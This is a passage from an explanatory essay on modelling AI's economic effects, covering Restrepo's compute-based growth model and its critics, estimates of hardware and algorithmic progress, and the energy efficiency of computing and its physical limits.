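When compute reaches 100 units, machines do all the bookkeeping and everyone works as a plumber. The next fourfold increase in compute, to 400 units, only doubles output because plumbing is now scarce. Plumbers' wages also double. Machines could already do plumbing, but until then compute is worth more in bookkeeping. At 400 units, a plumber's wage equals the value of the four units of compute that would replace her, so machines start to do plumbing too.

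From then on, hiring a plumber is equivalent to having four more units of compute, so the whole workforce is worth 400 units. Constant returns mean that doubling this combined total doubles both tasks and therefore output. Output is (Q + 400)/4, which is a straight line. Restrepo proves that the same happens with any number of tasks and any production function with constant returns:

Y = constant × (Q + the workforce measured in compute)

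Supplementary work that machines leave to people adds one more term, which does not grow with compute.

People still have jobs at the end, but a worker can never earn more than the value of the compute that would replace her. Supplementary work pays even less, since firms would automate it if wages reached that level. As Q grows, the fixed workforce becomes a negligible part of the total, labour's share goes to zero, and output grows at the same rate as compute. (An extension in which compute also does scientific research makes output grow faster than compute.)

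Supplementary work, as Restrepo defines it, is a narrower category than work whose elasticity of substitution is above one, although the economist Seth Benzell equates the two in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin). In a CES function with an elasticity of two, work whose amount stays fixed while output grows a hundredfold becomes ten times more expensive, and its price has no upper limit. By Restrepo's definition, that work is a bottleneck, and machines eventually do it.

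These results describe a limit, which may be some way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second and the compute equivalent of one person at 10^15 to 10^18. On those figures, the compute equivalent of eight billion people is 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. Even if machines could already do everything, compute would contribute very little to growth at first. Computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match the human total.

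How long that takes depends on the assumed path of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. At that pace the doublings would take between six and a half and eleven and a half years, and output would eventually quadruple every year. Restrepo correctly points out that his model does not produce a growth explosion, since that would require an explosion of compute, but the modeller chooses the path of compute.

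### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute can keep growing as Restrepo assumes. They point out that annual gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–13, though gains in specialised AI chips have held up longer. If performance per dollar stops improving, more compute requires proportionally more spending. Firms might then stop adding machines while people are still cheaper for many tasks, and compute would never become abundant.

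They also argue that some domains need enormous amounts of compute. Their example was the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI system then scored 16% and people averaged 62%. Later systems have scored far higher, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on that test, because a machine that can do a job may still be too expensive to use.

Restrepo's chapter, dated the same month as the comment, still sets the path of compute outside the model. He notes that his results only require compute to become large enough eventually. A slowdown in its growth would therefore only delay the results, but they might not hold if compute stopped growing.

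Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain how compute is produced. Such models could also generate faster growth than Restrepo's. Once output is proportional to compute, if people spend a fixed share of output on more compute and its price halves every two years, the growth rate of compute would double every two years, which is superexponential growth. Restrepo rules out both this possibility and the pessimistic one by setting the path of compute from outside the model.

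Second, the discussants challenge the assumption of constant returns to scale in labour and compute alone. Rare earth minerals and other scarce materials could limit growth even when machines do all the work. Restrepo's production function also includes what people want to consume, and people spend their money differently as they get richer, which violates constant returns.

Scarce materials matter for wages too. Restrepo argues that total wages can never fall below their level in an economy without AI. If they did, total output would rise if some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as they did before, and competitive markets would already have moved them there. But people in the zone would need land and materials, and the AI economy might have bid up the prices of both. Restrepo already conceded in the July 2025 draft that finite resources break the argument. In the October version,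 Restrepo adds that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from labour and scarce resources would still rise. A worker who owns no resources could still earn less than in an economy without AI.

Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and the plumbing example supports them. Suppose that machines cannot do plumbing until compute reaches 10,000 units, by which time a plumber earns 5. Once machines can do the work, her wage immediately drops by 80%, to 1, while output jumps from 1,000 to 2,600. She still earns twice what she would without AI. Restrepo's account of the transition allows for such sudden losses when algorithms limit automation. When compute is the constraint, as in the table, he finds that total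 wages rise smoothly.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. Restrepo, who considers this case in his conference slides, finds it hard to see work with cultural value as a bottleneck. He adds that even an art that people valued infinitely would support growing wages for only a select few. The discussants don't think the objection is serious for growth either. They describe a production function in which expanding any one task is enough for output to grow indefinitely, so AI would not need to do every task.

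### Comparing the four places

| Where progress enters | What the modeller sets | What the model determines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All output | growth of A | investment in every kind of capital |
| Price of machines | how fast P falls | how many machines people buy |
| Quantity of compute | growth of Q | what a unit of compute is worth |
| Compute needed per task | when machines can do each task, and how efficiently | whether using them pays |

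A modeller who represents all progress as a multiplier on total output assumes that it helps people and machines equally. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American private business since 1950 don't fit that assumption. They estimate that general progress and people's own improvement together came to about −0.1% a year, and that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, they estimate, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

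A model can produce the same path whether it sets the price of machines from outside or their quantity. In Hanson's economy after the transition, the stock of machines grows by 80% a year because people choose to buy that many. If a modeller set that growth directly, output would still grow by 45% a year and wages would still fall by 35%. But the two versions respond differently to other changes, such as general technology improving by 2% a year instead of 1%. When the price is set from outside, people use the extra output to buy more machines and growth rises by 4.3 percentage points, compared with only 2 points when the quantity is set and no extra machines can be added.

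Wages fall in both versions because machines increase faster than the land and other capital they work with. Restrepo's model has no such inputs, so in the long run the value of an extra unit of compute stays constant, and so do the wages of the workers it could replace. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages under full automation may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

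A modeller who assumes a price path also needs a theory of saving and investment, and the path's effect depends on returns to scale. In Hanson's model, steady growth depends on how fast the price falls. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) includes a model with no technical progress, in which people invest in AI workers as they would in any other capital. Growth in that model becomes explosive if an AI worker is cheap enough at the start, even if the price never falls.

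Modellers who assume a path for the quantity of compute don't need a theory of investment. This works well in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which asks how a given amount of compute should be divided between serving customers, improving AI and making it safe. It is less useful for studying long-run growth, because once machines do all the essential work, the assumed growth of compute determines the growth of the economy. If machines do only part of that work, the modeller needs another outside rate. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), growth is proportional to the growth of compute under full automation, but under partial automation it depends on progress in the tasks that only people can do.

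Representing progress as a fall in the compute needed per task requires the most detail, because the modeller has to decide which tasks it affects. In the plumbing example, halving the requirement for both tasks has the same effect on output as doubling compute, and once compute is plentiful it leaves wages unchanged. Halving it for only one task raises output by about 41%, whichever task it is. The wage rises from 1 to 1.41 if that task is bookkeeping, which only machines still do, but falls to 0.71 if it is plumbing.

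## Evidence on computing hardware and software

Hanson's model needs a rate at which computers get cheaper, and Restrepo's needs a path for the total amount of compute. Published estimates of progress in computing range from about 40% a year to more than tenfold a year. Much of that range exists because the estimates measure different things.

### Transistors, chips, dollars and totals

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Extra transistors make a chip faster only if its designers use them well, so performance per chip, in operations per second, can grow at a different rate.

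Price-performance is performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, performance per chip doubles and price-performance stays the same. Total installed compute is the combined performance of all the chips in use, so it can grow when people buy more chips, even if the chips never get better.

| Measure | Growth per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
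| Transistors per chip | 41% | Moore's law, with a doubling every two years |
| Performance per chip | 80% | Nvidia's P100 (2016) and GB300 (2025) |
| Price-performance | 49% | AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |
| Total installed compute | 160% | the year to mid-2026 |

The price-performance figure is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, and the total is from a data note published the same month in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that a single GB300 chip has roughly 200 times the performance of a P100 at about 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, these gains equal annual growth of 80% in performance per chip and 49% in performance per dollar.

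A growth model in which people decide how many chips to buy needs a measure of price-performance. This is q in the equation for investment-specific progress and the inverse of Hanson's P. Hanson's assumption that prices halve every two years means that price-performance grows 41% a year, a little below Epoch AI's figure.

Restrepo's model takes total compute as given, and most of the recent growth in that total has come from spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while price-performance rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore rose about fortyfold, and on a logarithmic scale three quarters of the increase came from spending. A modeller who used the growth of total compute as a rate of technical progress would overstate that progress by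 including the growth in investment.

### The long record

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 computing devices with calculation by hand. The paper defines one unit of computer power as the performance of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure.

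Nearly all of this improvement came after the 1930s. In 1909 Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported that its machine let a clerk add up in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the improvement over the century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold, or about 2% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55% a year.

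Nordhaus timed machines on standard tasks instead of inferring their quality from their components, and he found much larger price falls than those in the official statistics. Because nobody recorded how much people used computers for each task, he had to build his index by joining addition speed for early machines to complex tests for later ones. The index also leaves out software and networks.

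Thompson and colleagues cited the slowdown in microprocessors as evidence against Restrepo's model. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation did not start to fall more slowly until the mid-2010s. Progress in one kind of chip can slow while computing as a whole keeps getting cheaper, if users can move their work to another kind.

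### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 49% a year on the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter, divided by the money spent on them. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher merely because it works with less precise numbers. The data cover 24 kinds of chip over the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025. The 90% interval around the fitted trend is 36% to 66% a year.

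An exponential fits these three years badly. Price-performance grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and 79% a year later. Because growth was slow at both ends of the series, comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%.

The twelve quarters of data include only one big change of hardware generation. Epoch AI computed its interval by resampling those quarters, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate. The 49% estimate is more believable because comparing the P100 with the GB300, which are several generations apart, gives the same number. However, part of that longer gain came from redesigning chips around the matrix arithmetic that AI uses, a change that can't be repeated.

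Peak performance is also a specification. Performance on real workloads depends on memory, networking and software support as well, so it can grow at a very different rate. According to Epoch AI, installed capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Prices and technology

A price series includes the seller's profit margin. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $32,000. If a competitor appears and the price drops to $16,000, price-performance doubles even though the technology hasn't improved. In a shortage, a seller can raise its margin, which hides real technical progress. Either way the effect is temporary, because margins can't fall below zero or rise forever.

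For the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell, Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip therefore delivered 25% more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2023.

The average also mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so its prices include its relatively high profit margin. Google designs chips mainly for its own data centres, and Epoch AI values them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, but an unknown part of that gap is Nvidia's profit. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured price-performance would jump even if both designs stayed the same. Such a shift may be under way, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom,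 Google's partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Which series to use depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to replace an employee cares about the price it would pay, including Nvidia's margin. For the economy as a whole, that margin is income to Nvidia's shareholders, and only the production cost measures the resources used. Production cost would be better for estimating a long-run rate of technical progress, but chip designers don't publish it.

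### The price of a fixed level of performance

A company that uses AI wants answers or working code, and better software can supply them with fewer operations.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to reach a given score on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software). They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge, that each model used on the test. Then they fitted the equation

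log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

with scores on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes for a constant score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

To isolate the effect of software, they restricted the sample to open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% intervals.

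| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |

The 5.3-fold fall on the science test is the product of factors of about 1.2 for competition, 1.4 for hardware and 3.2 for everything else, which Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress. On the mathematics test, the competition factor is 2.5 and the algorithmic factor is nearly the same as on the science test. The fall on SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points and its interval includes no fall.

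The hardware adjustment is rougher than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite gives 30% as the yearly improvement in performance per dollar. That improvement lowers costs by only 23%, which would leave a factor of 3.5 for algorithms on the science test. However, the months they studied overlap with the Blackwell jump, when Epoch AI's series grew by about 80% a year. At that rate, the factor for algorithms would be 2.6 if the companies running these models had bought all their chips new. Both figures are still close to the estimate of "about threefold".

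The choice of sample matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, even those that were poor value for their time, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than better hardware alone would explain. They suggest that the developers of the other models had other goals, such as speed. The threefold rate therefore applies to the best-value models, and a firm gets it only if it keeps switching to them.

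Prices also fell at very different rates depending on performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of science scores to 31-fold for the highest. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* had earlier reported falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. Gundlach and colleagues get lower numbers partly because they account for the number of tokens used. Reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer because they work through a problem at length before answering.

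Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, and roughly half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per run. For a growth model that divides work into tasks, this means machines quickly get cheaper at tasks they already do, but the first machine able to do a new task may cost more than the first machine able to do the previous one.

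### Training efficiency

Most research on algorithmic efficiency deals with training, the computation needed to create a model in the first place. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assume that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k log F + b

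Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within Meta's LLaMA families, whose members share the same methods and data, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

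The weak point is k, because it appears in an exponent and comes from three families of four models each. The oldest LLaMA family implies an efficiency gain of 5-fold a year, the next 4-fold, and the newest 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to 50-fold.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lead author Anson Ho's best guess is that AI methods become ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He also explains why people should be suspicious of such a number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different.

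### What the estimates measure

One explanation for the measured gain is better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to heavy spending by AI companies on data labelling, and suggests that the older Llama 2 probably still beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability nobody tests for. On this view, developers have become much better at choosing what a model learns, and the gain applies to the skills they chose.

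Some of the better training data comes from other AI models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability for 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the method appears to be thirty times more efficient. This omission probably accounts for part of the very high estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A modeller might reasonably use this catch-up rate to study how AI spreads through the economy, but it would be wrong for predicting when the best models will improve.

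Another explanation is scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed. The innovations included the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Together, all the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap.

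But the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the model. It rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments, and extrapolating to the training compute used in 2023 gives 352-fold. This is a long extrapolation, since models in 2023 used about 100,000 times more compute than anything they tried with an LSTM. Including a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, and some smaller improvements, they reached a total of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

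If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention is one invention, the Transformer, yielding larger gains as training compute grows. Developers increased their training compute about fourfold a year, and that alone raised the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM by 63% a year. The same series of models shows no progress from year to year when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Algorithmic efficiency would then depend on investment in compute, which is a problem for models that treat progress as exogenous. A modeller who held compute fixed while efficiency kept rising at its historical rate would be assuming gains that nobody could obtain.

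Recent evidence from AI companies favours better training methods over scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported in December 2026 that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had argued that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. His examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ho, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had judged better algorithms less important than greater compute over the previous decade, but the data ended in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

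Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and o3 does more computation per answer than GPT-4o, so some of the 22-point gap comes from extra compute. Even so, the gap is hard to explain if efficiency improves mainly because training runs get bigger.

### How long a constant rate holds

About 50% a year is a fair estimate of hardware growth since the Second World War, averaged over a decade or more. Growth over two or three years can be much higher or lower, and before the war it was close to 2% a year. A modeller can defend assuming 50% for the next ten years or so, with a lower figure as an alternative because Coyle and Hampton found a slowdown.

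The record for software is shorter and less regular. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) fitted exponential curves to token prices and found that prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. For the most advanced models, an exponential curve explained only 3% of the variation, because reasoning models were released at much higher prices.

Progress in training has also been uneven. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's own figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2, though a change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the comparison. The nonprofit METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous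 two. According to AP, METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and credited much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. If METR is right, the rate of progress now depends partly on AI and is no longer exogenous.

Some forecasters multiply the rates of technical progress by the growth in spending. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. That may be a sensible forecast of how much AI companies will be able to do, but the 2.5 is growth in spending rather than technical progress. Without it, they expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

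Differences in the annual rate of software progress have large effects over a decade. If hardware improves by 50% a year, twofold annual software progress would make a fixed workload about 60,000 times cheaper after ten years. Threefold progress would make it about 3 million times cheaper, and tenfold progress, Ho's best guess for training, almost 600 billion times cheaper. Uncertainty about hardware matters much less, since Epoch AI's whole interval runs from a 22-fold to a 160-fold improvement over a decade.

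## Evidence on energy

Modellers often cite the improving energy efficiency of chips as a further reason to assume steady technical progress. The efficiency gains are large, but they add much less to the rate of progress than one might expect, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing and most of the gains come from the same engineering that makes chips cheaper.

### Three meanings of energy progress

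Energy progress can mean that a joule of electricity powers more computation, that electricity gets cheaper, or that an economy uses less energy per unit of GDP. Each of these belongs in a different part of a growth model. Suppose that output depends on capital, labour, compute, and the energy used for everything except computing:

Y = F(K, L, Q, BE)

Q is compute, E is the other energy, and B is how much useful work a unit of that energy does. Compute needs both chips and electricity:

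Q = the smaller of chip capacity and η × electricity

Here η is the number of operations per joule. A rise in η gives a data centre more compute if it has chips idle for lack of power, and otherwise only lowers its electricity bill.

Cheaper electricity comes from progress in power stations and grids. A model with a separate electricity industry would put a technology term in that industry's production function. A simpler model would have the price of electricity fall along a set path, as Hanson's model does with the price of computers.

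Energy per unit of GDP is total energy use divided by Y. It falls when B or η rises, but also when expensive fuel makes firms insulate their buildings or when people spend more on haircuts and less on steel. A modeller who estimates the growth of B from this ratio can therefore mistake these other changes for growth in B, a problem that also affects the Solow residual as a measure of technical progress.

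### The record on computation per joule

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) measured how many computations a machine could do per unit of electricity at full load, taking most of their performance figures from Nordhaus. This efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a pattern now called Koomey's law.

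The pace had already slowed by the time they published. Koomey reexamined the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so engineers could fit more of them onto a chip without raising its power use.

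| Machines | Period | Growth in computation per joule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | 55% a year |
| The same series | after 2000 | 31% a year |
| Supercomputers | 2009–2019 | 39% a year |
| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI | to 2024 | 40% a year |
| Leading AI chips, International Energy Agency | 2016–2025 | 30–40% a year |
| Nvidia's best data-centre chips | 2007–2025 | 55% a year |

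The supercomputer figure comes from Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*. For AI chips, the usual source is Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave that rate in November 2026. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports a similar range but adds that the gains are gradually slowing.

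The 55% in the last row is from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. Their series includes a roughly tenfold gain in 16-bit performance from circuits for 16-bit numbers and matrix arithmetic, which Nvidia added in 2016 and 2017. Spread over 18 years, that gain equals about 14% a year, and dividing it out leaves about 37%. The gain was a one-off, so 40% seems a better guide to the next decade than 55%.

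All the figures for AI chips describe the chip alone. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips draw only about 40% of a data centre's power at peak load, with the rest going to other server parts, networking and cooling. If chips became twice as efficient, while other computing equipment used as much energy per operation as before and cooling energy fell in proportion to the heat, the data centre's total energy use per operation would fall by 29% instead of 50%.

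Cooling has already improved a lot. According to the IEA, older data centres use 1.5 to 1.7 times as much power as their computing equipment, while the best large ones use 1.1 to 1.2 times as much. That ratio can't go below one, so the best operators have little left to gain from better cooling.

Energy per task has fallen far faster than energy per operation. The IEA estimates that it has fallen tenfold or more a year, and cites Google's report that the energy used for a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Much of this fall comes from software that needs fewer operations, so a modeller who already includes a rate for algorithmic efficiency has counted that part.

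### How many doublings are left

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room's temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. An operation erases far fewer bits than that, so the chip uses far more energy than his bound requires.

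Current transistor technology will reach its own limit much sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that limit from three parts for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors.

1. A transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would be unreliable, because heat could flip it. Reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more, and ordinary circuits lose that energy as heat when they switch. Ho and his co-authors allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.
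2. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. Real chips also need control circuits, so the range is 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.
3. Each switch also charges a wire. The energy this takes is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, times its length, times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per unit of length has barely changed since 2007, and complex logic would be very hard to run much below 0.1 volts.

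They then drew values at random from these ranges. Their central estimate of the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency, which allows 7.7 more doublings. If efficiency grows 40% a year, it would reach that limit 16 years after the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation either way gives between 5.4 and 10 doublings, so progress could stop as early as 2033 or as late as 2043. These dates are no more reliable than the ranges, several of which are educated guesses about chips nobody has built.

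The estimate leaves out optical and analogue computing, and circuits that recover their energy instead of releasing it as heat. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) proposes a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for devices beyond conventional digital transistors. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, and the central estimate of the limit from Ho and colleagues works out at 3.4. If the operations are comparable, conventional chips might reach most of the target range.

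If chip efficiency, η, grew by a constant 40% a year from 2022 to 2050, it would rise 12,000-fold, to about 60 times the central estimate of its limit. A model that runs that long should therefore let η level off or assume a switch to a new kind of hardware. Once η stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as the electricity supply, which makes energy a possible limit on growth.

### What efficiency does to the cost of computing

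The cost of an operation has two parts:

cost per operation = chip cost per operation + electricity price × energy per operation

Chip cost here includes everything except electricity, such as the building and the network. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment would cost $8.5 billion a year in total. In its model, the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is therefore about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total.

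If chips do 40% more computation per joule, each operation needs 29% less energy. Electricity is 7% of the total cost, so this saving lowers the total by 2%, and even free electricity would lower it by only 7%. Ho and colleagues used older figures, in which an H100 cost $30,000 and used $3,000 of electricity over five years. With those figures, the same efficiency gain lowers the combined cost by 2.6%.

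Cheaper electricity would not help much either, and there is little reason to expect it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that the average US price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. If AI pushes up the price of electricity, a modeller can't treat that price as exogenous.

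The 2% figure applies to a data centre that can buy as much power as it wants at the going rate, which many currently can't. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost, because it is hard to get enough power for new sites. If a company has money to spend but a fixed grid connection, chips that are 40% more efficient can give it up to 40% more compute. Ostrovsky thinks operators who can afford the chips will probably find the power, since xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days with gas turbines. The IEA is less sure that this works at scale, because turbines are also in short supply. Even if power stays scarce for some years, that is a reason to value efficiency more highly during those years, but a poor basis for a permanent growth rate.

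### Counting one advance twice

Suppose a new chip does twice as many operations per second as the old one, at the same price and power use. Performance per dollar and performance per watt have both doubled. The cost of an operation has halved, but a modeller who multiplied the two gains would conclude that it had fallen by three quarters.

Chips' performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved together. Koomey and colleagues explain that shrinking a transistor makes it cheaper and faster and reduces its power use. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that, across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year, while prices grew by 15% and power by 5%. These rates imply that performance per dollar grew by about 41% a year and performance per watt by about 55%.

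The cost formula avoids the problem by applying each rate only to its own part of the cost. With Epoch AI's 49% a year for performance per dollar, 40% for energy efficiency and a 7% electricity share, an operation next year costs 0.93/1.49 + 0.07/1.40, or 67% of what it costs this year. This is equivalent to progress of 48% a year, slightly less than the 49% for performance per dollar alone. Multiplying the two improvements (1.49 × 1.40) would give 109% a year, which after ten years would make computing 1,560 times cheaper instead of about 50 times cheaper.

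Electricity could eventually become the larger cost. If both trends continued for 16 years, its share of the cost would rise from 7% to 17%. If efficiency then reached its limit while chips kept getting cheaper, electricity would make up over 90% of the cost ten years later, and computing would almost stop getting cheaper.

### An AI sector in an energy model

Energy-economy models forecast energy use and emissions from assumptions about growth, prices and technology. They often let efficiency follow a path set in advance, because they have no theory of how engineers improve equipment. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, do this for AI. They add a computing industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates markets for energy and land, and run it for the United States. The new industry's electricity use is

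E = S × γ

where S is the number of operations and γ is the energy per operation, including cooling and networking. The path of γ comes from outside. S comes from the model and rises with income and falls with price. In the main runs, 1% more income raises the demand for computing by 2.5%, and a 1% higher price lowers it by 0.7%.

If γ stays fixed, AI uses about 420 terawatt-hours a year in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of all US electricity. In the "Slow" scenario, performance rises by 180% per decade (11% a year, if that means a 2.8-fold improvement), and electricity use is somewhat lower than with γ fixed. In the "Rapid" scenario, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, which is 34% a year. Electricity use then drops so far that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

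But 34% a year is slower than the 40% that Epoch AI reports for leading chips, so the fault is more likely in the modelled demand for computing. With γ fixed, electricity and computing grow at the same rate, so computing in the baseline only doubles between 2030 and 2050. By comparison, the world's installed compute grew by 160% in the year to mid-2026. A model in which demand depends mainly on national income misses most of that growth, and almost any realistic efficiency path will then outpace the demand it predicts.

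The study is more useful for its comparison of assumptions. Raising the income response from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Faster efficiency gains delay the point at which growing demand outweighs them, sometimes by decades, but demand can catch up later if the gains stop in 2035.

### Rebound

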